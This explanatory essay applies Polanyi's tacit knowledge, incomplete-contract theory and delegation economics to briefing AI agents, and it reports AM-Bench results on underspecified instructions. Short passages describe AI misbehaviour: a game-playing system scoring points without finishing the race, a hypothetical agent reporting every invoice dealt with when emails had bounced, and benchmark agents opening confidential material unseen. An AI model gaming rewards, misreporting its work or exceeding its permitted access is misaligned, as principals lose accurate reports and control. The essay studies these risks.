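# Tacit knowledge and the difficulty of specifying tasks for AI agents

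## Why people cannot tell an agent everything it needs

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as files, browsers and email. The principal is the person or organisation the agent acts for. The specification is everything the principal tells the agent about the goal, the facts, the limits and the standard of quality. Writing a specification is much like briefing a new employee. It is difficult because people rely on more knowledge than they put into words, and because no agreement between two parties covers every case that may arise. Philosophers and economists studied these two difficulties long before AI agents existed.

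In a hypothetical case, the owner of a small business gives an agent access to her accounts and email and writes one line: "Chase the overdue invoices." She considers an invoice overdue only a week after its due date, but does not say so. Her ledger runs two days behind the bank, so some customers it lists as overdue have already paid. One customer is disputing a delivery, and she has promised another an extra month. She has not told the agent whether it may telephone, offer instalments, add interest, mention a solicitor or suspend deliveries, or whose name should go at the end of the email. The agent also cannot tell whether the job is finished when every customer has had a reminder or only when the money has arrived. Such an instruction is underspecified, meaning it omits or leaves ambiguous something the agent needs in order to do the task as the principal intends.

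More ambitious instructions have the same gaps, with more money at stake. In *Governing AI Agents*, the legal scholar Noam Kolt (2025) imagines a user who tells an agent to make $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months from an investment of $100,000. Kolt raises several questions that this instruction leaves open: whether any platform will do, whether implicit limits apply to the agent's conduct, when it must report back or seek consent, and whether it may hand parts of the work to other agents.

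### Knowledge that people use without stating it

The business owner could add some of the missing information in five minutes, but she would struggle to write down other parts at all. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called this sort of knowledge tacit. *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) starts from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person uses but has not stated, and in some cases cannot state. The usual examples are riding a bicycle and recognising a face, but Polanyi also included tradition, inherited practices, implied values and prejudgments. Much of what a business owner knows about her customers is tacit knowledge of this broader kind.

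Polanyi's explanation starts from a distinction he drew in an earlier article between what people attend to and what they rely on while attending to it. Someone who recognises a friend attends to the face and relies on the set of the eyes, the line of the jaw and many other clues. People can name what they attend to, but they are uncertain about the clues or entirely ignorant of them. In *The Logic of Tacit Inference* (1966), Polanyi called the clues the proximal term, the thing recognised the distal term, and the act that joins them tacit knowing. Looking harder at the clues does not help, because a clue loses its meaning once a person attends to it alone. The owner who reads a two-line reply from a customer and concludes that the customer will not pay also relies on clues she cannot fully name. If asked for her rule, she might mention that the reply was short and gave no date. An agent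 that applied only those two signs would misjudge many honest customers who write short emails.

The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle drew a related distinction in the 1940s between knowing that something is true and knowing how to do something. He argued that knowing how cannot consist in knowing a set of rules, because people can apply a rule well or badly. If applying it well required a further rule, applying that rule well would require another, and so on without end. Written rules can still be useful, as cookery books are to people who can already cook, but Ryle's argument limits what a longer specification can achieve. If the owner adds "be firm with customers who are often late", the agent must still judge what firmness looks like in a particular email.

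Polanyi's phrase covers both knowledge that people could state but have not and knowledge that they cannot state, and the two call for different responses. The sociologist Harry Collins separates them in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), which divides tacit knowledge into relational, somatic and collective. Relational tacit knowledge is what people could describe in principle if someone made the effort. The promise of an extra month is relational knowledge that the owner left out because she forgot it or because everyone in her office already knows it. A summary of Collins on the blog Commoncog adds that people sometimes withhold such knowledge deliberately. The owner, for example, may prefer not to write down that she thinks a customer is close to bankruptcy.

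Somatic tacit knowledge is knowledge of how to do things with the body that people cannot describe, such as how to balance on a bicycle. It matters a great deal for building robots but rather little for an agent that works through files and email. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and Collins's example is the rules for using a language. Cycling also draws on it, since riding in traffic requires understanding what other road users expect. In the invoice case, it includes how many reminders a customer will tolerate, when a polite stock phrase starts to read as a threat, and what a supplier may decently ask of a customer who has just lost a relative. These conventions differ between trades and countries, and people learn them by living and working among others who share them.

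Collins, in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, calls the relational kind the key to distinguishing the three kinds. It is also the most useful of the three for a person writing instructions, because with effort they can put this kind of knowledge into words. An hour with the customer list would bring out the promise, the dispute and the slow ledger. If they spent that hour trying to define a decent tone, they would only produce a paragraph of adjectives.

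The boundary between the two is less settled than the classification makes it look. Michael Piore, a labour economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has watched factories install new equipment since his doctoral research. In *Tacit Knowledge and the Future of Work Debate*, he describes how the engineers who designed a machine, or the vendors who sold it, run it first and then hand it over to workers with less formal training. The workers come to understand the machine differently from the engineers, often alter it, and have great trouble putting their understanding into words. Piore considers it an open question whether anyone could ever codify what they know.

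He also criticises the habit of breaking jobs into separate tasks and studying each alone, because much tacit knowledge concerns how the tasks affect one another. This criticism also applies to delegation. The owner who chases a payment also sells to the customer, hears about his troubles and decides on his next discount. When she tells an agent to "chase the overdue invoices", she delegates one of these tasks but does not pass on what she knows about how it affects the others.

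### From programming a task to instructing a trained system

Economists used Polanyi's observation to explain why computers had changed some kinds of work and not others. In *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth*, the MIT economist David Autor (2014) explained that a conventional program follows steps laid down by a programmer, who must first understand the whole sequence. Programmers can write such steps for running payroll or alphabetizing a list, but not for breaking an egg over the edge of a bowl, identifying a bird from a glimpse or writing a persuasive paragraph, because people do these things without knowing what rules they follow. People know more than they can tell, so they cannot write full rules for much of what they do. Autor called this limit Polanyi's paradox.

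Autor described two ways for engineers to cope with the paradox. The first was to simplify the surroundings until a machine needed no judgement. Kiva Systems' warehouse robots, for example, only moved shelves across a level floor, while people handled all the goods. The second was machine learning, which Autor described as an attempt at an "end-run" around the paradox. In his example, an engineer who tries to define a chair by its legs, arms, seat and back soon finds chairs without backs or legs, but if she loosens the definition, it also includes tables. A learning algorithm doesn't need a definition, because it estimates from a large set of pictures labelled by people which features make the label "chair" more or less likely. Developers then apply the resulting statistical model to new pictures.

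Autor found the results of the time inconsistent. He also suggested that an algorithm that works from appearance may have trouble telling a chair from a traffic cone, because a chair is defined by its purpose, being made for a person to sit on. Piore reads him as claiming that machines could never fully substitute for human tacit knowledge, and calls that conclusion premature. Autor was more guarded in his own text, where he reported that computer scientists disagreed about how far learning from examples would go. It has since gone far enough that language models write persuasive paragraphs on request, although nobody ever produced the rules for writing one.

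Training solves the problem for tasks with plenty of examples. An agent may have learned from business letters how a payment reminder usually reads. But it could not have learned from them that this owner waits a week before sending one, or what she would consider a good outcome with a customer who pays late but buys a lot. She has to tell the agent these things, which Polanyi's paradox makes difficult. Programmers once had to state every step of a task, whereas she can leave most of the steps to the agent but must still state the aim, the particular facts and the exceptions. She also has difficulty checking what the agent assumed where she told it nothing. Autor noted the irony that a trained program is itself something of a black box to the people who made it.

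Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist, argued in Communications of the ACM, under the heading "Polanyi's revenge", that instructions are still useful and that agents should not have to learn everything from examples. He accepted that rules had failed for tasks such as recognising faces, where people have no conscious theory of what they do, but he objected that developers had gone on to treat all knowledge as if it were tacit. He cited researchers who trained a system on billions of examples to solve Rubik's Cube, although the puzzle has simple rules. He also reported, as anecdote, that companies were turning their standard operating procedures into data so that a system could relearn them. He compared this to a new employee who refuses advice on how the company works and insists on learning by watching. The employee might discover something that nobody had noticed, but would be very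 inefficient in the meantime.

Kambhampati was writing about how developers build systems, and part of his complaint is weaker now that language models accept written procedures as input. The rest also applies to principals. An owner already knows the payment terms, the list of disputed deliveries and the rule about waiting a week explicitly, or could put them into words after a few minutes' thought. If the owner leaves them out and hopes the agent will infer them from old emails, Polanyi's paradox does not explain the result.

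### Delegation and incomplete contracts

Tacit knowledge is one reason a person's account of a task falls short. The economics of delegation adds another, which would hold even if she could put everything she knew into words. It starts from the principal-agent relationship, in which one party (the principal) engages another (the agent) to act on its behalf and gives it some authority to decide. Kolt names Michael Jensen and William Meckling's *Theory of the Firm* (1976) as the classic paper. They wrote about managers who run companies that other people own, and counted three costs of the arrangement: what the principal spends on watching the agent, what the agent spends on giving assurances, and the loss that remains because the agent's decisions still differ from those that would serve the principal best.

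In theory, a complete contingent contract could remove that loss by fixing what the agent receives for every action in every state of the world (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018, *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*). Nobody writes such contracts. Even an agreement that looks complete, such as one to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200, omits things both parties would take for granted. The buyer does not expect to pay for rotten peas, and the seller does not expect to deliver if a hurricane has destroyed the crop. An agreement that does not settle what should happen in every circumstance is called an incomplete contract.

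Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield collect the reasons economists and lawyers have given for this and match them to the design of a reward function, which scores how good each action is in each situation during a system's training. The table lists their pairs alongside the invoice instruction.

| Why contracts stay incomplete | Counterpart in a reward function | In the invoice case |
|---|---|---|
| The parties cannot think of every circumstance | Designers overlook side effects | The owner never imagined that a customer might offer goods in place of money |
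| Thinking and drafting take effort | Engineering and design take effort | Notes on forty customers would take longer to write than the reminders |
| Nobody can describe or verify the term clearly enough | No known method can teach the reward | Two readers would disagree on whether an email is "firm but friendly" |
| The parties plan to renegotiate when they know more | Designers plan to revise the reward | The owner wants to see the first replies before she decides about instalments |
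| The parties expect a court to fill the gap | Designers expect a third party to complete the reward | A quarrel over damaged goods will go to the firm's solicitor |
| One party gains by staying silent | Designers hide information from the system on purpose, or a system acts to preserve its present reward | The owner does not reveal the lowest settlement she would accept, in case the agent lets it slip |

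Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that errors in a reward function are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", but they do not regard every gap as a failure. An owner who waits until she has read some replies before deciding about instalments will make a better decision, and how much she should specify at the start depends on how much effort that takes.

### An agent without wages or leisure

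Much of the economic theory concerns agents who have interests of their own. A human debt collector would like more pay for less work, and he knows better than the owner how hard he tried. Economists therefore look for contracts under which the agent gains when the principal does. One remedy is to sell the agent the business for a fixed sum and let him keep whatever he earns, which works if he has the money and can bear the risk. Factoring companies do roughly this when they buy unpaid invoices at a discount and keep what they collect.

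An AI agent earns no salary and has no free time to protect, so people need not worry that it will shirk for the sake of leisure. But Kolt doubts that the usual forms of incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work on agents that make decisions people cannot interpret, at great speed and scale. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield consider another remedy, selling the firm to the agent. For an AI system, they conclude, this would require its designers to give it the true human utility function, a full account of what people value, which nobody knows how to write down.

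Even when an agent wants only to serve its principal, her written instruction can fail to convey what she wants. If she writes "Chase the overdue invoices", the agent might send a stern reminder to a customer who has an extra month to pay, because it does not know about the extension.

The agent in that thought experiment is loyal, but Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield question whether loyalty can be assumed. Drawing on the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, they argue that a system acts on the reward function its designers actually wrote, which can differ from what they wanted. An AI agent that at first seems to share its designer's goal, because the designer set it, may therefore be pursuing a different one. For example, OpenAI trained a system to play a boat-racing video game and rewarded it for points. The system found that it could score highly by circling around the targets, and it never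 finished the race. When a trained system and a person pursue different rewards, each may act in ways that leave the other worse off. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call such a system weakly strategic. They reserve "strongly strategic" for systems that might manipulate people or rewrite their own reward, and they describe their analysis of those systems as more speculative.

The results of an AI agent that runs on a language model can differ from what people intended for two reasons. The developer's training may reward something slightly different from what the developer meant, and the owner's instruction may leave out part of what she meant. If training had favoured reports that sound complete, the agent might tell the owner that it had dealt with every invoice when three emails had bounced. Telling it more about her customers would not prevent this, so she would need to check the work. Hadfield-Menell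 and Hadfield support this possibility with an argument and a vivid example from a game, which do not show how often an office agent behaves this way. Their argument is enough to reject the general claim that an AI agent has no interests of its own, if "interests" means aims that differ from the principal's. The narrower claim that the agent does not want her money or an afternoon off still stands.

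### How shared norms complete a contract

If contracts are always incomplete, it is a little surprising that people can hire one another with brief instructions and rarely get disastrous results. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain this with an example from earlier research on AI safety. Designers reward a robot for carrying boxes across a room that contains no obstacles. Someone later puts a vase of water in the robot's path, and the robot knocks the vase over because its reward depends only on the boxes. A person paid by the box to do the same job would walk around the vase.

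A worker avoids breaking the furniture because her contract contains more than its words. Courts and customs add implied terms, including one against such damage. If she ignores it, her employer may charge her for the damage or dismiss her, other employers may hear of it, and she may feel ashamed. The implied terms also protect her, since nobody would hold her to finishing the job if her employer had locked her out. Both sides know in advance that a process they can expect to be neutral will fill the gaps, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that this knowledge makes it rational to sign an incomplete contract.

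Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think that writing a community's norms into a machine is as impossible as writing a complete contract. The right action changes with the setting. If the boxes hold medical equipment that injured patients need at once, nobody minds if the vase gets broken, unless it is sacred to those patients. A human worker can predict which actions the people around her would condemn, and is reluctant to take them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution for AI will need counterparts to both this ability and this reluctance. They distinguish this from learning one person's preferences, since a norm belongs to a group.

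In Collins's terms, these norms are collective tacit knowledge. Nobody could write them out in full, so ordinary delegation depends on the other person already knowing them. A new bookkeeper knows not to phone a debtor at midnight or write to his neighbours, although no employer thinks to forbid it. Language models have learned many such norms from text since 2018, which is relevant to how long the skill of specifying tasks will stay valuable. But norms cover only what a competent stranger would know. Even a bookkeeper with twenty years' experience would have sent a reminder to the customer who had been promised an extra month, because nobody had told her about it.

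## Deciding whether to delegate and how much to spell out

A principal can often do the work herself, so delegating a task to an AI is worthwhile only if writing the instruction and checking the result take her less time than doing the task. In *Management as AI superpower*, a post on his blog One Useful Thing, Ethan Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship at the University of Pennsylvania, bases the choice on three variables: how long the task would take her, how likely a single attempt by the AI is to meet her standard, and how long she spends requesting, waiting for and evaluating each attempt. If a task takes an hour and the result takes half an hour to check, she should delegate it only if the AI is very likely to succeed. If the task takes ten hours, spending several hours working with the AI may be worthwhile.

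Mollick taught a four-day class in which executive MBA students, few of whom had written code, built start-ups with AI tools. He estimates that they got about ten times as far as earlier students had in a whole semester, and he thinks the key was telling the AI what they wanted. The estimate is an experienced teacher's impression, and the earlier students had no such tools, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of good instructions from that of the software.

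Mollick applies his variables to GDPval, an OpenAI study in which AI models and experienced professionals did the same tasks and other experts judged the results. The tasks took the professionals seven hours on average, and checking an answer took an hour. GPT-5.2 tied or beat the professionals 72% of the time, and OpenAI has since released stronger models. Mollick calculates that a person who tries the AI once on every task, and does the work herself when it fails, saves an average of three hours per task. The AI's successes save her about five hours per task on average (0.72 × 7), and checking takes one, which leaves four. His figure of three therefore implies that writing the prompt takes about an hour.

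### What a longer instruction costs and saves

Mollick counts writing as part of each request. Counting it separately is clearer because a principal can write an instruction once and use it for several attempts, and because the time she spends writing changes the chance of success. Suppose she spends *w* minutes writing and *c* minutes checking each attempt, and each attempt succeeds with probability *p*. She needs 1/*p* attempts on average, so her expected total is *w* + *c*/*p* minutes.

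The following figures are invented. The owner of the small business would need 180 minutes to chase her overdue invoices herself and 20 minutes to check a batch of reminders the agent has drafted. In five minutes, she can write little more than "Chase the overdue invoices." In thirty, she can add the most important facts and exceptions, and in ninety, notes on nearly every customer.

| Minutes spent writing | Chance that an attempt is acceptable | Average number of attempts | Expected total in minutes | Bad batches among those she accepts, if she misses one in ten |
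|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25% | 4 | 85 | 23% |
| 30 | 80% | 1.25 | 55 | 2% |
| 90 | 90% | 1.11 | 112 | 1% |

Delegating with any of these instructions is quicker than doing the job herself, but the thirty-minute version saves the most time. It takes 25 minutes longer to write than the five-minute version and saves 55 minutes of checking. Another hour of writing saves less than three minutes per batch, because the agent already succeeds four times out of five. She would have to use the ninety-minute version 22 times before it saved more time overall than the thirty-minute one. If she chases invoices once a month, many of her notes would be out of date by then. Writing instructions takes less time when a suitable document already exists. Mollick reports that film directors' shot lists, architects' design documents and the Marines' five-paragraph orders all work well as prompts.

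The expected totals assume that attempts are independent, so one failure does not make the next more likely. This is doubtful when the agent fails because the instruction omits a fact. If the owner has not mentioned the customer with an extra month to pay, every attempt may include a reminder to him. In the extreme case, where a second attempt always fails if the first one did, she should try once and then do the job herself. The expected totals become 160, 86 and 128 minutes, and the thirty-minute instruction still has the lowest total. In practice she would probably notice the wrong reminder and add a line about the extra month, so a short instruction followed by a correction can take less time than in either calculation.

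The totals also depend on her recognising every bad batch. If she misses one in ten, nearly a quarter of the batches she accepts under the five-minute instruction are bad. Her average time would fall from 85 minutes to 67, but only because she would sometimes accept a bad batch and stop early. Under the thirty-minute instruction about 2% of accepted batches are bad, and under the ninety-minute one about 1%. That difference justifies the extra hour of writing only if a bad batch would take her more than about 70 hours to put right.

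The owner can correct the reminders only until they are sent, so the calculations above hold only if she reads them first. *Intelligent AI Delegation*, by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind, lists reversibility among eleven characteristics of a task that affect how to delegate it. The list also includes verifiability, meaning how easily someone can check the result, and subjectivity, meaning how far success is a matter of preference. For consequential tasks, the paper argues, the cost of monitoring an AI agent may make a person the cheaper choice.

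Tomašev and colleagues also draw on research in aviation and medicine to explain why people give too little detail when they delegate. Experienced staff underspecify requests because they wrongly assume that juniors share their knowledge, and juniors hesitate to object. An AI agent may be similarly reluctant to challenge a request, because training has inclined it to agree and follow instructions.

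Skill at checking also affects whether a person should delegate at all. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task herself, hand it to an AI, or hand it over, check the result and redo whatever she finds wrong. In the paper's illustrative figures, the worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. If she catches half of the AI's errors, delegation raises the success rate to about 78%. If she catches fewer than about 38%, delegation lowers it below her original 75%. As her skill improves, her best choice in the model jumps from one way of working to another at a threshold, so two workers with almost the same skill can behave quite differently. In the model, a worker may also sensibly delegate to save effort even when her employer loses by it.

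### When to give a rule and when to leave a choice

The owner also has to decide what to settle in her half hour of writing and what to leave to the agent's discretion. If she could write an instruction for every contingency without effort, she would have little reason to leave anything open. Melumad, Mookherjee and Reichelstein, in *Contract Complexity, Incentives, and the Value of Delegation*, note that under the standard theory, which puts no limit on the length of a contract, delegation at best equals central control. They therefore study the value of delegation when a contract can cover only a limited number of contingencies.

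The economist Bengt Holmström set out the basic model of discretion in 1977. As *Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023) summarises it, the agent knows more than the principal but prefers somewhat different decisions. If the principal gives him discretion, he uses his information but also bends the decision in his own favour. She chooses only which decisions to allow, and does not try to change his preferences with bonuses or fines.

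Ottaviani (2000), in *The Economics of Advice*, works through a simple version. The circumstances, *x*, are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The principal wants the decision, *a*, to equal *x*, and her loss is (*a* − *x*)², so a large error is much worse for her than a small one. The agent knows *x* but wants *x* + *b*, where *b* is his bias. With full discretion he always chooses *x* + *b*, and she loses *b*². If she instead fixes the decision at ½, her average loss is the variance of *x*, which is 1/12. So full discretion is better than a fixed rule if the bias is below about 0.289. Holmström showed that she can do better still by letting the agent choose any decision up to 1 − *b*, which cuts her loss to *b*² − (4/3)*b*³ for any bias up to ½.

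In the invoice case, the decision might be how much extra time to give a customer who asks for it. Suppose the right answer is anywhere from 0 to 30 days, depending on the customer's emails and payment record, and the agent is always too lenient by the same amount. The table gives the average squared error, in days squared, for three invented levels of leniency.

| Agent too lenient by | Full discretion | Fixed rule of 15 days | Discretion up to the best cap |
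|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 9 | 75 | 7.8 (cap of 27 days) |
| 9 days | 81 | 75 | 48.6 (cap of 21 days) |
| 15 days | 225 | 75 | 75 (cap of 15 days) |

An agent that is three days too lenient is worth trusting, and a cap adds little. If the agent is nine days too lenient, full discretion is slightly worse than the fixed rule, but discretion with a cap beats both. At fifteen days, the agent always chooses the cap, so the owner may as well give it the rule. A fixed rule also works better when circumstances vary less. If every customer deserved between 10 and 16 days, a fixed 13 days would produce a loss of only 3, which is less than the loss from even the agent that is three days too lenient.

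Ball and Gao confirm, for a broader range of cases, that the best cap falls as an informed agent's bias rises, but their paper focuses on an agent who must first make an effort to learn the circumstances. The principal may then gain by forbidding the decision the agent would make if uninformed, because this gives the agent more reason to learn the circumstances. If the owner suspected that the agent was offering everyone 15 days without reading their emails, she could rule out 15 days. With an AI agent, though, it would be simpler to ask it to quote the email that justifies each offer.

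The owner could also ask the agent what it has found and set the extra time herself. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) compares this kind of consultation with delegation, and finds that a principal should delegate to a better-informed agent as long as their conflict of interest is not too large relative to her uncertainty about the circumstances. Consultation loses information because an agent that wants longer extensions has a reason to exaggerate, and a principal who knows this will discount its reports. If the agent is three days too lenient, the theory of strategic communication that Ottaviani reviews implies that it can credibly report only whether the right figure is above or below 9 days. The owner would then grant either 4.5 or 19.5 days, and her average squared error would be about 28, compared with 9 if she let the agent choose. Dessein also found that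 keeping a veto usually makes the principal worse off unless the conflict is extreme.

### When the agent misreads the principal

Because an AI agent has no wages or leisure to protect, the nearest equivalent of Holmström's bias is a systematic misreading of what the principal wants. For example, an agent that has learned from courteous business letters might offer every debtor more time than this owner would. *Welfare-Opaque Income* (Zhang, Xu and Chen, 2026) makes the distinction formally in a study of taxation. An agent with no objective of its own can still depart from a person's wishes if it misunderstands them. The losses in the table stay the same because they depend on the size of the error, not its cause, but some of the advice changes.

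A self-interested agent will not drop his bias because someone asks him to, but an agent that has misread the owner may do better once she corrects it. If she knows that it is three days too lenient, she can tell it to be stricter. Errors she does not know about are harder to deal with. According to *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026), the loss from giving full discretion to an AI of unknown bias is the square of the average bias plus the variance of the bias. If an agent is right on average, but equally likely to be nine days too lenient or nine days too strict, the owner's loss is therefore 81, which is more than under the fixed rule.

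An owner whose agent may be too strict needs a floor as well as a cap. Laussel and Long (2019) study voters deciding how much power to leave to a politician whose preferences they do not know, and find that the best arrangement has both. The range between the floor and the cap should widen when voters are less certain about future circumstances, and narrow when they are less certain about the politician. An owner trying an unfamiliar agent could likewise start with a narrow range and widen it as she learns how the agent interprets her instructions.

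Describing a misreading by a single number is also a simplification. *Delegation without Priors* (2026) allows the bias to rise or fall steadily with circumstances, and Zhang and colleagues note that errors may appear only past some threshold or even change direction. An agent might be too soft on small debts and too harsh on large ones. In 4,500 runs, they had five AI models choose working hours from menus that listed income, fatigue, unmet need and an overall score for each option. When asked for faithful service, the models chose the option with the highest score in essentially every run. When the researchers added a conflicting objective, one model mostly chose lower incomes, another mostly chose higher ones, and a third moved in both directions. The added objective caused these departures, so they do not measure ordinary misreading, but they make it risky to assume that one model's bias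 carries over to another.

The same experiment shows that an agent told which facts matter may still not weigh them as intended. The models' rankings agreed with the intended standard when the researchers gave the models explicit scores. The rankings agreed much less when the models had only a formula for the score, and hardly at all when they had only the underlying quantities.

Holmström's model also assumes that the agent knows the circumstances and the principal does not. The agent may learn things from forty customers' emails that the owner doesn't know, but it doesn't know about the extra month the owner promised one of those customers. Discretion is useful only for decisions that depend on what the agent can see.

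Dessein's case against consultation also weakens if the agent has only misread the owner, because it then has no reason to exaggerate what it found. She can ask it for the facts or keep a veto over its drafts, and the main drawback is the time this takes her. His argument becomes strong again if training has given the agent aims that differ from hers, because its reports may then serve those aims.

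*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) comes closer to the problem of misreading by considering an agent that shares the principal's payoffs but holds different beliefs. The principal should be willing to delegate every possible decision only if she "totally trusts" the agent, meaning that whenever she learns the agent expects some quantity to reach a certain level, she comes to expect it too. Hardly any agent could meet that standard across all of her affairs, so she needs to judge each kind of decision separately.

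### Keeping the right to decide

An owner who approves every draft may still have delegated the decisions in it. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In its model, a subordinate proposes a project and the principal may overrule him. If she has learned enough to judge the options, she picks the one she prefers. Otherwise she keeps formal authority but he makes the decision, because she approves his proposal rather than risk replacing it with something worse.

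In the simplest version of the model, a project the agent prefers is also the principal's favourite with a fixed probability, which measures how far their aims agree. Suppose the owner studies eight of forty drafts closely enough to judge them and approves the rest. If the agent's choice matches hers nine times in ten, she gets the result she wants in about 92% of cases, which may be good enough. But the agent has decided 32 of the 40 cases, and if its choices matched hers only half the time, the figure would fall to 60%. She could not tell which situation she was in by glancing through the remaining drafts.

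Aghion and Tirole identify overload as one cause of this loss of control. A principal with formal authority over too many activities has little time to learn about each, so she approves many poor proposals. AI agents that produce work in minutes can easily put a small business owner in this position.

Aghion and Tirole also explain why a principal might choose to give up formal authority. A subordinate who knows that nobody can overrule him has more reason to search for good projects. This benefit is doubtful for an AI agent with no private stake in its proposals, so the principal loses little by keeping formal authority. But she controls the outcome only if she can judge the work. If she asks an agent to draft a legal claim against a debtor and cannot tell a sound claim from a weak one, she has handed the decision to the agent, no matter how long her instructions were.

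### A test for the level of detail

A principal can choose how much to write by asking a few questions about the task and about each line she might add.

1. Can she, or someone she can ask, tell a good result from a bad one? If not, more detail will not give her control, and she should find a competent checker or keep the task.
2. Would many different results satisfy her? Mollick obtained a complete adventure game in the style of the 1980s from one short prompt, because he had no particular game in mind. In such cases a few lines are enough.
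3. Is the same answer right nearly every time? She should write it down as a rule.
4. Does the right answer vary with things the agent can see? She should leave the choice to the agent, within a range that is narrower the less she knows about how it interprets her.
5. Does the answer depend on something only she knows? She should supply the fact or keep the decision.
6. Will the line save more time than it takes to write? In the invoice example, ten more minutes of writing that raised the chance of success from 80% to 85% would save about a minute and a half of checking per batch. She would have to use the instruction seven times to recover the ten minutes, unless the line also prevented an expensive mistake.

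The owner can judge a reminder when she reads one, and the right wording and amount of extra time depend on what each customer has written. So she adds two sentences to the instruction "Chase the overdue invoices": "Choose the wording of each reminder yourself. If a customer's emails give a good reason, you may offer extra time, up to 21 days."

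## Stating the goal and supplying the facts

The owner has told the agent what it may decide for itself, but not why she wants the invoices chased, what result she expects, or which records to trust. "Chase" could mean sending reminders, drafting them for her approval, or only listing who owes what. She could state each of these points in a sentence or two, unlike her tacit knowledge.

### What happens when part of an instruction is missing

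In *AM-BENCH*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how such gaps affect an agent's work. They adapted 48 tasks from two existing benchmarks, including scheduling a meeting, filtering bank transactions, transcribing speech and setting permissions on a shared directory. For each task they wrote one full set of instructions and six incomplete ones, in which the goal, the context or the limits were either ambiguous or missing. The goal is the final state and the deliverable the principal wants. The context covers the inputs, the sources and practical details such as how to submit the result. The limits ("constraints" in the paper) are what the agent may open or do and what it must leave alone.

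In one task, the full instructions are to count the lines in a file and submit the number. In the version with an ambiguous goal, the agent is asked for "a suitable summary" of the file, and the version with a missing goal names the file but omits what to do with it. In a sales-report task, the full instructions name the authoritative source of data. The ambiguous version refers only to the available sources, and the version with missing context also omits how to submit the report.

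Huang and colleagues ran five models (two from DeepSeek, two from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, and GLM-5.3) in each of four harnesses. A harness is the software that gives a model tools, manages its context and passes on its questions. They ran every combination three times, for a total of 20,160 runs. A run succeeded only if a software check found that the agent had finished the task and stayed within the limits. The last column of the table gives the average number of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, which users usually pay for.

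| Instructions | Finished the task | Stayed within the limits | Success | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | 107,000 |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 127,000 |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 120,000 |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 181,000 |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 166,000 |
| Limits ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 126,000 |
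| Limits missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 138,000 |

When the goal was missing, agents left the task unfinished but broke no rule in 80% of runs. Many gave up early, while others searched for a long time. The median run used fewer tokens than with full instructions (58,000 against 74,000), but the longest tenth of runs each used more than about 289,000, against 195,000.

Ambiguous context increased token use the most. Agents used about 69% more tokens than when the context was complete, and they still succeeded in little more than a quarter of runs. Huang and colleagues think some of the extra tokens went to searching for and comparing possible sources. Their records for GLM-5.3 in the Codex harness fit this explanation. On the tasks with complete records, that agent consulted a distracting source in about 1% of runs with full instructions and 75% of runs with ambiguous context.

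When the instructions left out the limits, the agents finished slightly more tasks than they did with full instructions, but they broke a rule in every task they finished. A principal who looked only at the result could easily miss the violations. In one task, DeepSeek V4 Pro produced the same report, byte for byte, in all twelve runs that the researchers compared, although it had opened confidential material in only some of them.

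A model that does well with full instructions can do badly with incomplete ones. OpenAI's two models had the highest success rates with full instructions and the lowest averages across the six incomplete versions. GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate fell from about 84% to 17%. The effect of the harness varied by model. Switching from OpenClaw to NullClaw raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's average success rate by 8.6 points and lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's by 8.1.

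One good result is also weak evidence that an instruction is clear. When the goal was ambiguous, a given model and harness succeeded at least once in three attempts on about 40% of tasks, but all three times on only 11%. With full instructions, the figures were 85% and 67%.

### How harsh the test was

Several features of the design probably make these scores lower than a principal would see in ordinary use. The software checked every run against the limits in the full instructions, including limits the agent had not been told about, and the researchers had deliberately placed restricted tools within its reach. In a meeting-scheduling task, the version with missing limits also told the agent to use any validation material that seemed useful, and the description of the tool that supplied this material no longer warned that it was privileged. An agent that opened the material was arguably following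 its instructions, so the 0% in the table is a poor guide to how often an office agent would break an unstated rule.

The scoring of goals was strict too. An agent asked for "a suitable summary" might sensibly describe what the file contained, but it failed unless it submitted the number of lines. The checks also required particular steps, and in one run GPT-5.6 Sol failed a task even though its output passed. Still, a principal who has one result in mind but asks for something vaguer may also get reasonable work that she has no use for.

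Each run had a limit of 300 seconds. Leaving out the runs that reached it raises success by at most about three points in any row, so the time limit does not explain the differences between rows. Each kind of gap lowered success on at least 45 of the 48 tasks. But nearly a quarter of runs failed even with full instructions, and more explanation from the principal would not have prevented those failures.

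### Questions that received no answer

A clarifying question is an agent's request for information or permission that the instruction did not give. Agents in AM-Bench could ask such questions, but nobody replied, so a run that sensibly stopped to ask usually counted as a failure. Huang and colleagues estimated how answers would have changed the results. For each run that contained a question, they substituted the average result of the same model and harness on the same task with full instructions. They left the other results unchanged.

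| Gap | Runs that asked | Success without a reply | Estimated success with a full answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal ambiguous | 13.2% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Goal missing | 31.8% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context ambiguous | 11.7% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Context missing | 15.6% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Limits ambiguous | 5.8% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
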